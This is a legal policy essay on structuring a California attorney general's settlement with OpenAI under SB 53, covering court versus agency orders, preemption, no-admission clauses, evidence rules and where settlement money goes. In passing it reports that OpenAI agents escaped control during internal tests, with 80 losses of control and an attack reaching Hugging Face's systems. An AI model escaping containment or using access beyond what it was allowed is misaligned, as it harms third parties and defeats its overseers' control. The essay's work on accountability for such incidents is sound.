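Facebook's 2020 settlement, like Twitter's, combined a court order with an FTC order. In May 2023 the FTC proposed changing its own order to temporarily pause new features and limit the use of minors' data. Meta asked the federal court to stop the agency, arguing that only the court could change the settlement. The judge held that he had no jurisdiction because the detailed duties were in the FTC's order.

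Meta also sued the FTC in a separate case on constitutional grounds. The D.C. Circuit (2024) denied Meta an injunction during the appeal, observing that by consenting to the order Meta may also have consented to the FTC's usual procedures for changing it. According to the FTC's transcript (2024), Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, responded before the commissioners that November that Facebook had clearly agreed to modification in its 2012 order, that the 2020 order contained no such statement, and that one had to assume the omission was deliberate. The FTC concluded that it had the power to change the order anyway, subject to the appeal in the first case.

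Meta won that appeal in May 2025. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Judge Randolph (2025) wrote for the court that the text of the two documents did not resolve the question. He relied on the trial judge's opinion approving the deal, which described the detailed duties as part of the court's own order. The trial court therefore kept its power over those duties, and the appeals court sent the case back to it.

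X and Meta each wanted its duties to be read as part of a court order. X wanted this so that a judge could remove them, and Meta so that the FTC couldn't add to them. The wording was almost identical in the two cases, but X lost and Meta won.

The dispute is still unresolved. Mealey's *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (2025) reports that a judge put the constitutional suit on hold in July 2025 to await the other case. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) quotes the government's reply that Meta settled knowing the law let the agency modify its orders. On November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer told the D.C. federal judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (2026). None of the stricter terms the FTC proposed had taken effect after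 three and a half years, during which OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

A California settlement can avoid much of this by putting every duty in one court judgment and stating who may ask to tighten it and on what grounds. Multistate deals make this harder because each state may need a judgment from its own court. Many states in the Meta settlement did, so a change Meta opposed might have to go before dozens of judges.

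### If federal law overrides the state statutes

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, but Congress does not appear to have preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of mid-November 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling.

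Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9 to block Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague, regulates development in other states and restricts the company's speech by forcing it to change how it trains its Grok model. The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. As of May 1 the court had not ruled, and a group convened by the governor had already proposed a narrower replacement.

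The ruling would not bind California, and SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, not discrimination. But a frontier developer could use all three of xAI's arguments to challenge SB 53. The speech argument may be the most serious, since SB 53 works mainly by requiring companies to publish information.

Losing the statute could also undo settlements based on it. In *System Federation No. 91 v. Wright* (1961), railroad unions had agreed to a decree against favoring union members, and Congress later allowed contracts that required workers to join a union. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have modified the decree to match the new law. If Congress displaced SB 53, a developer that had settled could likewise ask a California court to modify its injunction, since a change in the law is an express ground for doing so there.

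In its judgment with the states, Meta waived the right to challenge the judgment later on the ground that federal law preempts it, but kept the right to challenge the state laws themselves. If OpenAI agreed to the same clause in an SB 53 settlement, it could still sue to have SB 53 struck down. If it won, or if Congress preempted the statute, California could no longer bring new SB 53 cases, but OpenAI would remain bound by its judgment.

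The clause has limits:

- It covers only preemption. If a judge struck down SB 53 as a violation of free speech, OpenAI could argue that it had never waived that ground. An AG should ask for a waiver covering any later decision that the statute is invalid.
- It binds only the company. The Justice Department could still argue that a state enforcing such a judgment is enforcing a displaced law.
- It can't authorize what federal law forbids. If Congress required developers to keep certain test results secret, a judge could not order OpenAI to give them to a state's tester.

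*American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) gives the state some support against the Justice Department's likely argument. Federal law barred states from enforcing their own rules on airline prices and services, but the Supreme Court let passengers sue over the airline's own promises about its frequent-flyer program. California would say that OpenAI likewise made its own promises. The comparison is imperfect because the airline made its promises to customers, and no prosecutor had threatened to sue it.

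A careful AG would also write out each duty in full instead of referring to SB 53, and would base the settlement on the UCL and nuisance law as well. Bonta's suit already rests on both. A federal statute could override them too, but Congress has usually found it harder to displace a state's general law against deception than a law aimed at one industry.

Developers will resist a waiver because it could leave the settling company as the only one with state testing duties. That objection is reasonable, and an AG could answer it with a better rule for when the duties end.

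### When the duties should end

The simplest alternative to a fixed date is to end the duties after good performance. A developer might be released after two years in which it missed no isolation check, filed every report on time and caught every fault the assessor secretly planted. This rewards the right work, but it also gives the company a reason to hide incidents. The two years should therefore restart after an incident the company concealed, but not after one it reported promptly.

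An order could also last for a set number of model generations, such as three. Counting each release as a generation would not work, because a company could release three models within months. The settlement could instead count a new generation only when the developer trains a model with at least three times the computing power of the last one counted, so three generations would mean 27 times the original amount. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the order would last a little over two years. Developers can also make models much more capable without using more computing power, which this method would not count. An order of this kind needs a minimum of perhaps five years, and a maximum of ten in case training runs stop growing.

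A term that ends a settlement's duties when an equivalent law takes effect is the hardest kind of ending to write, because the parties have to define "equivalent" before the law exists. SB 53 offers a useful model. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53. A settlement could likewise compare a new law with each duty separately. A law that required equally fast reports would then end the reporting duty but leave the testing duty in place.

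Illinois's audits will probably cover only a developer's own framework, so they should not replace an assessor who examines specific promises about containment. A weak federal law that preempted SB 53 should not end a settlement's duties either. The company should have to ask the judge to compare the two sets of duties, and the settlement's duties should continue until the first audit under the new law is complete.

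## Settling without admission, and later lawsuits against the company

A settlement can also affect lawsuits by people who never signed it, such as customers, parents and shareholders. Companies insist on a no-admission clause to limit that effect. According to PPC Land, Meta's 2026 judgment with the states has a long one, in which Meta denies the allegations and any liability to the states. The agreement is not an admission that Meta did wrong or broke any law, and it sets no standard of care (the level of caution the law expects) in other countries or in US states that didn't take part. It is also inadmissible in other proceedings, except where a court needs it to approve, interpret or enforce the deal. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), Meta asserted that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times".

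The disclaimer about the standard of care does not cover the states that signed. A parent suing Meta in California could therefore argue that the settlement shows what a careful company would do for teenagers, though the rules of evidence would make that hard. OpenAI would probably ask for a disclaimer that covers California too. Bonta has no reason to agree to one, because a promise to check a test environment's isolation before each session describes reasonable care well.

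### What a jury can hear about a settlement

A no-admission clause binds only the parties that signed it. In a lawsuit brought by someone else, the judge decides under the rules of evidence whether the settlement can be used. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a party from using a settlement, or statements from the negotiations, to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. A judge can admit them for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

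An exception lets prosecutors in a federal criminal case use what a company said while negotiating with a public office, such as an AG's, that was exercising its regulatory, investigative or enforcement authority. If OpenAI's managers told Bonta's lawyers why they resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7, federal prosecutors could later quote them. Careful defense lawyers will therefore keep engineers out of such meetings, and the AG will learn less.

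Under section 1152 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use what a company paid or promised to settle a matter as proof that the company is liable for the loss. Section 1154 bars a defendant from arguing that a claim was weak because the claimant accepted less. A private plaintiff might still have some basis for offering OpenAI's deal with the state as evidence, by arguing that it settled the state's claim and not hers.

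California gives plaintiffs more room than federal law does to use safety improvements that a company made after an accident. The federal rule excludes them as proof of either negligence or a defect. California's section 1151 stops a plaintiff from using them to prove negligence, but the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. Someone who claims that a model was defective could therefore try to show the jury the safeguards that OpenAI added under a settlement. OpenAI would argue that section 1152 excludes them because the company promised them in a compromise.

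### Findings bind a company, and agreements usually don't

A company that loses at trial may be unable to contest the questions the court decided against it in later cases, even against a different opponent. This rule is called issue preclusion. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had proved to a judge that Parklane sent its shareholders a false and misleading statement. The US Supreme Court let shareholders rely on that finding in their own suit, although a jury would otherwise have decided the point. Trial judges can refuse to apply the rule this way if the plaintiffs could easily have joined the first case or if the result would be unfair to the defendant.

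A judge's ruling in Bonta's suit could work in much the same way. If the judge found that OpenAI had misled the public about its test controls, a customer suing over the same statements might not have to prove it again. In California a judgment has this effect only after the appeals are over, and the finding must have been necessary to the result. In 2004 a federal appeals court threw out an order that held Microsoft to about 350 findings from the government's antitrust trial, because the trial judge had not limited the order to necessary findings.

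A stipulated judgment seldom binds the company in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) explained why in *Arizona v. California*, a dispute over water rights. A Native American tribe had accepted $15 million to settle its claims over land at the Fort Yuma reservation. The tribe had argued that the government either had taken the land, and so owned it, or was trespassing on land the tribe still owned. The payment didn't show which theory was right, so it couldn't settle who owned the land in a later case. A payment from OpenAI would be just as ambiguous, because Bonta alleges misleading statements, unsafe practices and a nuisance, and OpenAI could say it paid to settle any of them.

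The Court recognized an exception where the parties clearly intend their agreement to settle an issue for later cases. An AG could ask for a clause under which people injured by the company would not have to prove certain facts in their own suits, but few companies facing other plaintiffs would sign it.

The timing of a settlement therefore matters to outsiders. The Meta agreement came in the second week of trial, as Calvert notes, before the court had made any findings on the states' claims. In New Mexico, a jury found Meta liable after a trial that Motley Rice, the state's trial counsel, says lasted six weeks.

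Antitrust law deliberately treats litigated judgments and settlements differently. Under the federal Clayton Act, private plaintiffs can use a final judgment won by the government as prima facie evidence, but not a consent judgment entered before any testimony is taken. Meta would have settled too late to qualify for that exception. SB 53 has no similar rule, so a frontier developer can wait until the trial is going badly and still settle without helping private plaintiffs.

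### What private plaintiffs can still use

The AG's complaint is the most obvious help to later plaintiffs. Their lawyers can use it to see what to ask for, though it isn't evidence. Courts have disagreed about how freely those lawyers can borrow from it. In 1976 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the removal of references to an SEC complaint from a private suit because the SEC case had ended in a consent judgment. Many judges have since let plaintiffs repeat factual allegations from a government complaint if their lawyers investigate them independently.

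Internal documents are more useful than an admission. EPIC points out that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications, which the states obtained through discovery, and that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. A settlement can leave such documents under a court's confidentiality order, but an AG can bargain for their release. When the consulting firm McKinsey paid $573 million in 2021 to settle most states' claims over its advice to opioid makers, it admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to the publication of its internal documents on that work, which gave the public more information than a one-line admission would have.

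The public mostly sees summaries of auditors' reports, so plaintiffs will have to win access to the full reports in court. A breach of the settlement helps plaintiffs most, because it is new conduct that the no-admission clause doesn't cover.

### Facebook's shareholders

Facebook expressly denied the FTC's charges when it accepted its 2012 privacy order. The denial did not help the company after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, when shareholders demanded its internal records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They wanted evidence for a *Caremark* claim, an oversight suit against directors that is named after a 1996 case and requires proof of bad faith. Boeing's directors later faced a suit of this kind.

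To get Facebook's records, the shareholders needed only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim for Positive Violation of Law* (2019) quotes the court as calling this the lowest burden of proof known in Delaware law, whereas a *Caremark* claim is possibly the hardest kind to win. In May 2019 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights ruled for the shareholders in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation*, writing that the FTC order had put Facebook under "a positive obligation" to take specific steps to protect its users.

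The obligation made the shareholders' case easier, whether or not the FTC's original charges were true. Directors can take business risks that turn out badly, but they can't choose to break the law. Bloomberg Law reported Slights's view that a claim is significantly easier if the company has shirked a duty such as complying with a consent decree. The law firm Morris James adds that Facebook, like Meta in 2026, had to give the order to its directors and officers.

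The shareholders next turned to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Partially Grants Section 220 Demand* (2021) reports that Slights ordered Facebook to produce its directors' electronic communications about that deal. The shareholders later alleged that the board had overpaid to protect Zuckerberg, and sought at least $7 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

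The trial, the first on a *Caremark* claim, opened on July 16, 2025. The parties settled the next day, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) reported, and Zuckerberg never had to testify. The $190 million settlement was less than 3 percent of what the shareholders had sought. Insurers will pay under the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Claims Journal notes that the money goes to Meta, not the investors. Scott+Scott, a law firm for the shareholders, says Meta also agreed to reform its whistleblower program and its policies on director independence and insider trading.

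That is a modest result for seven years of litigation, and it gave Facebook's users nothing. They had their own class action, which Meta settled in 2022 for $725 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. But the shareholders' case did reach trial, so the threat to directors was real. A frontier developer's lawyers will notice that shareholders can more easily use exact duties in a lawsuit after a breach, which gives the company another reason to ask for vague ones.

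OpenAI's investors may find it harder to sue after a settlement. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can normally demand, so they are much less likely to obtain directors' emails. Most of OpenAI's large investors are also its business partners and have little wish to sue it.

### The private suits against OpenAI

Private plaintiffs already have cases pending against OpenAI, mostly about ChatGPT. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a California man alleges that the GPT-4o model fed his religious delusions during a manic episode in 2025 and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He sues under product liability, negligence and the UCL, and names Altman as a defendant. He also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week before releasing the model. He supports this allegation largely with public remarks, including a former safety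 researcher's criticism and an employee's comment that "we basically failed at the process".

An admission in Bonta's case would do little to help Lines. Bonta is suing over agents that escaped during internal tests in 2026, and California's evidence rules generally don't let a plaintiff prove carelessness on one occasion by showing carelessness on another. An admission in Florida's case, which concerns ChatGPT itself, would help Lines far more. Hugging Face, or customers whose datasets the agents accessed, would gain most from an admission to Bonta.

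SB 53 makes an AG's findings more valuable than they would be in most consumer cases, because the public can neither sue under it nor request incident reports. An injured person could still try to use a breach indirectly. Section 669 of the Evidence Code presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a statute designed to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. But the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer had ignored its framework, with the proof in the developer's own files, and that the breach caused her injury. A court might also find that the legislature meant to prevent catastrophes, not injuries like hers. An AG's published account could solve only the problem of proving the breach.

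Lines also brings a claim for negligent undertaking, which can make a company liable if it takes on the job of protecting people and does it carelessly. A developer that promises a state it will test its models and then tests them badly could face the same claim. This is probably why a company cares as much about the standard-of-care clause as about the admissions clause.

### The SEC's rule against denials

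The SEC long had a middle position between requiring admissions and letting companies say what they liked. From 1972 it settled cases that involved a sanction only if the defendant agreed not to deny the allegations publicly. Most defendants admitted nothing either, so lawyers called the policy "no admit, no deny". The policy did almost nothing to help private plaintiffs, because defendants could still deny the allegations in testimony and in lawsuits to which the SEC was not a party.

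The SEC repealed the rule in May 2026. Its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the agency's only remedy for a denial was to ask a court to reopen the case, and that it knew of no instance in which it had done so. The agency also found it hard to decide which social media posts counted as public, and noted that most federal agencies had no such rule. The SEC will not enforce past defendants' promises, but it can still negotiate for admissions.

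Critics had called the rule a gag. Two federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld it, while two judges on a third questioned whether it was constitutional. The Ninth Circuit warned that broader wording in particular settlements could raise different issues. In May a petition for Supreme Court review of the Ninth Circuit's decision was still pending.

Some lawyers had feared that without the gag rule the SEC would demand tougher settlement terms. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* suggests that little may change if the agency thinks defendants' promises not to deny its allegations had little value. A state should be slower to give up such promises, because without one a company can keep defending the disputed claim, as Pieces Technologies could with its accuracy figure after settling with Texas.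 A frontier AI settlement could let the state reopen the case if the company denies any of a short list of agreed facts. That would be narrower than the SEC's usual wording, which also covered statements "creating the impression" that a complaint had no factual basis.

### Should a state insist on an admission?

Supporters of requiring admissions argue that a company allowed to pay and deny everything learns to treat enforcement as a business expense, and that injured people must then prove again what the government already knew. FTC Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted against the 2012 settlements with Facebook and Google because both companies denied the charges. Boeing's case partly supports the argument about injured people. In January 2021 the company admitted to prosecutors that its employees had deceived regulators about the 737 Max. That November it accepted liability to the families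 of people killed in the second crash, who gave up punitive damages in return. The admission probably helped the families, though Boeing also faced strong evidence from the crash itself.

The evidence that admitting guilt deters later misconduct is weaker. An affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing of OxyContin, yet Purdue pleaded guilty to new federal crimes in 2020.

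The main objection to requiring an admission is that companies will refuse to settle. Suppose private claims against a developer total $1 billion, and an admission would raise the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent. The admission would then cost the company an expected $200 million. In Bonta's suit, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted only the 80 losses of control, so the admission would cost 500 times as much. An admission can also endanger insurance, since directors' policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once it is established. Insurers might not have paid Facebook's $190 million if the directors had admitted wrongdoing.

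Nobody seems to have measured how many settlements a demand for admissions would prevent. The SEC concedes that it is difficult to estimate how much the parties value being able to deny allegations. Past cases suggest that a defendant's willingness to admit wrongdoing depends on who else could sue. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms admitted that their staff had discussed business on personal phones without keeping the required records, and paid the SEC more than $1.1 billion. Customers could rarely show that missing messages had cost them money, so the admissions carried little extra risk. Liggett, a small cigarette maker that had more to gain from settling than from defending the industry, admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer and gave 22 states documents to use against its larger rivals.

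Admitting anything would be riskier for OpenAI, because other states and private plaintiffs are suing it. Bonta would do better to ask for facts than for an admission that OpenAI broke the law. The settlement could list when each loss of control happened, which monitors were running, when staff noticed and whom they told. OpenAI would agree that the list was accurate while denying liability. Its lawyers would fight to stop private plaintiffs from using the list as evidence, and Bonta might have to agree to that to get the list. He should still insist on publishing it, because other developers could use it to find the same faults in their own test environments.

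## Where settlement money goes

The label a settlement gives to a payment makes little difference to the company beyond its tax bill, but it matters to the state because it determines who may spend the money and on what. If an AG wants a frontier developer's payment to improve the testing of AI models, the settlement has to provide for that. Otherwise the money will mostly go to the general budget or to consumer-protection enforcement.

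### Where penalties go by default

Under section 17206 of California's Business and Professions Code, half of any Unfair Competition Law penalty the AG wins goes to the county where the court entered the judgment, according to the version in LegalFix's *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter* (2019). The county can use its half only to enforce consumer-protection laws. The other half goes to the state's Unfair Competition Law Fund, which the AG can use for investigations, lawsuits and "implementation of judgments", but only after the legislature appropriates the money. Penalties under the separate false-advertising law carry a similar restriction, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

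Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, so the city would get half of any UCL penalty. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000, and the state's $200,000 share might not cover a year's pay for one experienced AI engineer.

When California's AG sues jointly with a district attorney or city attorney, the money instead goes wherever the court approves (FindLaw, *California Code, Government Code*, 2025). If San Francisco's city attorney joined the suit, Bonta could ask the judge to send a larger share to the state's enforcement work. The statute doesn't list permitted recipients, so a judge might also approve a payment to a testing fund.

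SB 53 does not specify where its penalties go, either in the enacted bill in LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) or in the section in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). By contrast, the California State Controller's Office's *Summary of Changes* lists a California law on in-vehicle cameras that puts the AG's penalties in the General Fund, the state's main budget account, and another that puts penalties for missing reports in a civil-rights enforcement fund. Money with no assigned fund normally goes to the General Fund, so SB 53 penalties would presumably go there too.

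It is a little perverse that a $2,500 UCL penalty would help pay for the next investigation while a $1 million SB 53 penalty would be absorbed into a budget of more than $200 billion. An AG who settles both claims at once should therefore assign as much of the payment to the UCL claim as the number of violations can support.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't appear to specify where the money goes either, and the state's general laws give its AG less discretion. The AG must pay penalties into the treasury. According to the New York State Senate's *Payments, transfers and deposits* (2024), an agency can't keep settlement money in its own account for more than 30 days, and the state can spend it only under an appropriation.

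Section 63(16) of New York's Executive Law, as published in Justia's *2025 New York Laws*, goes further by barring state officials from agreeing to a settlement that gives an agency, the company or a third party "control or discretion" over how the company's money is spent. The exceptions include payments to identified victims and to local governments, money for cleaning up pollution, and the statewide opioid settlements. None covers AI. Governor Andrew Cuomo and AG Eric Schneiderman had argued publicly in 2014 over who would control $613 million from JPMorgan Chase, and the provision gives the legislature the final decision in any such dispute.

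New York's AG has more control over investigation costs, which an assurance can require the company to pay. According to Justia's *Costs Recovered* (2025), the AG may spend recovered costs on the case that produced them. The money could pay for an engineer who examined a developer's logs, for example. However, the comptroller can move unspent balances to the general fund if the budget director requests it.

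### What the other labels allow

Few of OpenAI's customers lost money because of the July attack, so restitution would probably be a small part of a deal. OpenAI could agree to pay for Hugging Face's cleanup, but a judge probably couldn't order that under California's Unfair Competition Law, because OpenAI never took money from Hugging Face. Disgorged profits would be hard to direct toward testing, because the law that gave California's AG the power to seek them puts the money in a state fund for victims of consumer fraud.

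Abatement money is more promising because a court can supervise how the recipients spend it. The $305 million lead paint settlement went to the ten California cities and counties that had sued, to make homes safe, rather than to the state's General Fund. Bonta can label settlement money from OpenAI as abatement because he has also sued the company for public nuisance.

A settlement can also include a cy pres payment, which goes to an organization that was not harmed, on the theory that its work will help people like those who were. These payments are politically contested. The US Justice Department banned most of them in 2017, allowed them again in 2022 and banned them again in 2025. The ban doesn't apply to state AGs.

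A company can deduct restitution and remediation from its federal taxable income if the settlement identifies them as such, but it can't deduct a penalty. At the 21 percent corporate rate, labeling a $200 million payment as remediation could save a profitable company $42 million. An AG can offer that label in exchange for a larger payment, though the deduction is worth less to a developer that is still losing money.

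### Tobacco, Volkswagen and opioids

Three large settlements were meant to use companies' money to fix the problems those companies had caused. Volkswagen's settlement, which also required the company to have a monitor, did this in two ways.

| | Money | Who decides how to spend it | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco foundation (1998) | About $1.7 billion | An 11-member board | Research and education to reduce smoking, especially by young people |
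| Volkswagen mitigation trust (2016) | About $2.9 billion | State agencies, with a bank as trustee | A fixed list, mainly replacing old diesel engines and vehicles |
| Volkswagen charging investment (2016) | $2 billion over ten years | Volkswagen, with California approving plans for its $800 million share | Charging stations and promotion of electric cars |
| Opioid settlements with four companies (2021) | Up to $26 billion over 18 years | State and local governments | At least 85 percent on opioid addiction and its effects |

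The tobacco foundation is the best precedent for a new institution. It began as the American Legacy Foundation and became Truth Initiative in 2015. The national associations of governors, attorneys general and state legislators each chose two directors, and those six chose five more, mostly experts in health. No tobacco company had a seat on the board. The foundation's "truth" advertisements told teenagers how cigarette makers had misled them. A 2005 study estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. Some of the researchers worked for the foundation, but few settlement programs have any measured results.

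Two terms of the 1998 tobacco settlement threatened the anti-smoking foundation it created. The largest payments to the foundation would continue after 2003 only if the signatory companies kept 99.05 percent of the cigarette market. They lost sales to companies outside the deal, so the payments stopped. The settlement also barred the foundation from vilifying any person or company, and Lorillard, one of the signatories, accused it of breaking that rule. The foundation won in Delaware's Supreme Court in 2006, after more than four years of litigation.

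The states received most of the tobacco money, about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with no rules on how to spend it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 the states put about 23 percent toward budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent toward tobacco control. A separate account is a weak safeguard. Under New York's *Tobacco settlement fund* statute, for example, the comptroller holds the money in a separate account unless another statute directs otherwise, and in 2003 the state sold bonds backed by future payments to help close a budget gap.

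Volkswagen's mitigation trust left states less discretion. Each state named an agency to propose projects from a list of eligible types, and the trustee paid only for those that qualified. States had to publish a plan, and anyone could count the buses they replaced. The trust worked because the settling governments knew in 2016 which engines caused the pollution and what would replace them. Nobody could write a comparable list for frontier AI that would stay useful for ten years.

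Volkswagen was allowed to own the charging network it built, and it set up a subsidiary, Electrify America, that now runs roughly a thousand stations across the country. Drivers complained for years about broken chargers. Rival charging companies objected, with some justification, that the government was helping Volkswagen enter their market. In 2022 Siemens bought a minority stake in a deal that valued the subsidiary at $2.45 billion, more than Volkswagen's whole commitment. A frontier developer with a similar obligation could benefit by building a testing platform that its competitors then had to use.

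The opioid settlements were designed to keep governments from diverting the money, as many states had done with tobacco funds. They list approved uses, such as treatment and the overdose drug naloxone, and many states created advisory councils. But the 2021 deals require public reports only on money spent for other purposes. When KFF Health News and its academic partners tried to trace more than $6 billion that governments received in 2022 and 2023, they found that about a third had been spent or committed and another third was in reserve. They could not trace the rest. Greene County, Tennessee, used most of its early settlement money to pay off debt.

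### What Meta's payments can fund

Meta's 2026 settlement, worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, leaves most spending choices to each state. Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts* that most of the money would go to the states' consumer-protection funds and that some states would direct part of theirs to mental health and media literacy programs.

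California's terms show how loose an earmark can be. The Attorney General's Office describes the state's payment as earmarked for preventing or remedying "mental health or other harms to young Californians associated with social media use". That wording would cover research into Instagram's design, but also almost any school counselor, because most teenagers use social media. The legislature and governor will decide how to spend a significant portion of the money. If lawmakers spent it on counselors and cut the existing counseling budget by the same amount, young people would be no better off. The ten annual payments make such a cut easier, since lawmakers can plan on the income.

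Consumer-protection funds suit the AGs, who can use them to enforce the settlement. The funds also give an AG's office an interest in large payments. The public can't easily tell whether an office accepted weaker protections for teenagers in exchange for more money for its own work.

### Who should control the money

Legislatures have a strong claim to control settlement money. Voters elect them to set priorities, and an AG with its own source of funds can escape the scrutiny that other agencies face each year. An AG may also choose recipients for the wrong reasons. West Virginia AG Darrell McGraw settled with Purdue Pharma for $10 million in 2004 and distributed the money himself, including $500,000 for a pharmacy school. Federal officials later demanded a share because Medicaid, which the federal government partly funds, had paid for many of the prescriptions. New York's settlement law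 makes an exception when its rule would cost the state federal funds, so its drafters evidently considered such disputes.

But legislatures also divert money. In 2012 California received about $410 million from the National Mortgage Settlement, in which large banks paid for foreclosure abuses. The state used much of it to relieve its budget. Housing groups sued, and state courts ruled that officials had unlawfully diverted $331 million, despite a 2018 law the legislature had passed to defend the diversion. The state restored the money in its 2020 budget, too late to help homeowners who had faced foreclosure in 2012.

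The mortgage case also shows that a state can offset settlement money by cutting the receiving office's other funding. LegalFix's version of section 17206 directs the civil penalties from that settlement to the California Department of Justice "for the purpose of offsetting General Fund costs". The state could give the department less from other sources, so the penalties didn't necessarily pay for any extra investigators. New Jersey's 2025 budget gave $45 million of opioid money to hospital systems over the objections of the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin.

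The best safeguard is probably a precise purpose written into a court's judgment, since that gave the California housing groups something to enforce. But they needed years of litigation, and a term requiring the state to maintain its previous spending would have helped them detect the problem sooner. Independent trustees can act faster because they can refuse to pay. Public reports should cover every payment, whereas the opioid deals left out payments for the approved purpose. To limit favoritism, an AG can choose the purpose and let others choose the recipients.

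### Paying for tests of frontier models

A settlement with a frontier developer could pay for independent evaluation, computing power for outside testers, or technical staff for the state, and each use needs a different label.

| Use | Label in California | Label in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation fund | Abatement, or a payment to a third party | Probably barred without a new law |
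| Computing power for outside testers | Payment to the University of California, or a duty on the company to supply it | A duty on the company to supply it |
| State technical staff | UCL penalties | Investigation costs, or the RAISE Act's charges on developers |

An evaluation fund should pay for work that no single developer would commission, such as building new test networks or measuring how often models recognize a test. The developer would pay for the tests in the sample clause. At $300 an hour, 400 staff hours for improving the model's performance and 200 for attacking its safeguards would cost $180,000 per model. If OpenAI paid $200 million into the fund at signing, the fund could spend 5 percent a year, or $10 million, on grants and probably keep going indefinitely. The payment would equal less than four days of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

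In California, a research fund is better labeled as abatement. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's experiments endanger the public, and the state can't know that the danger has ended without reliable tests. This argument is strongest for research on containment and weaker for research unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, such as work on models' knowledge of biology. If a judge rejected the nuisance claim, the court would have no basis for ordering such a fund, but the parties could still agree to one as a payment to a third party, provided it stayed within the scope of the complaint.

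New York's law would almost certainly prevent its AG from creating the same fund, because a board outside the state government would control the money. In a multistate settlement, the ban applies only to New York's claims, so California could put its share into a fund while New York signed the same settlement and sent its own share to the treasury. New York's legislature could also add an exception for AI like the one it wrote for opioids.

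California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, within the University of California if possible. A State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft described the cluster's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The final law emphasizes wider access to computing and research that benefits the public, and doesn't mention safety tests. A 14-member consortium must recommend a design and funding sources by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature appropriates money for the work.

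The law lets the university accept private donations for CalCompute. A payment under a court judgment may not count as a donation, because the company has no choice about making it. The donation clause also takes effect only with the same appropriation. Bonta could avoid both problems by having OpenAI pay the university directly under a grant agreement that reserves the computing time for outside testers. Cash would be better than credits on OpenAI's own systems, where the company could see what the testers were doing. Testers could use the university's computers to build new tests and to test models with published weights. To test unreleased models, they would still need time on the developer's chips, which the settlement would have to guarantee in a conduct term.

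**State technical staff.** UCL penalties can pay for engineers who read compliance reports, since section 17206 covers the implementation of judgments, but the legislature would still have to approve the spending each year. Fines are also a poor source of salaries because they arrive irregularly and give an office that depends on them a reason to prefer violations to compliance. Fees avoid both problems. According to LegiPlex, a draft of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have created a Frontier Model Division and a fund for it from developers' fees. New York already charges large developers for the costs of its new office and could hire engineers there.

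An evaluation fund would need protection from both OpenAI and Bonta. OpenAI should pay everything at signing, because annual payments would let it threaten to stop, and the tobacco foundation lost its largest payments through a condition it couldn't control. The settlement should not give the company a board seat or a non-disparagement clause. Nor should OpenAI be allowed to count toward the settlement money that the OpenAI Foundation has already promised to give away, such as the $25 billion it announced in 2025 for health and AI resilience. The settlement could adapt the tobacco foundation's method of choosing directors by letting the AG, the University of California and a national scientific academy each name two, who would then choose the rest.

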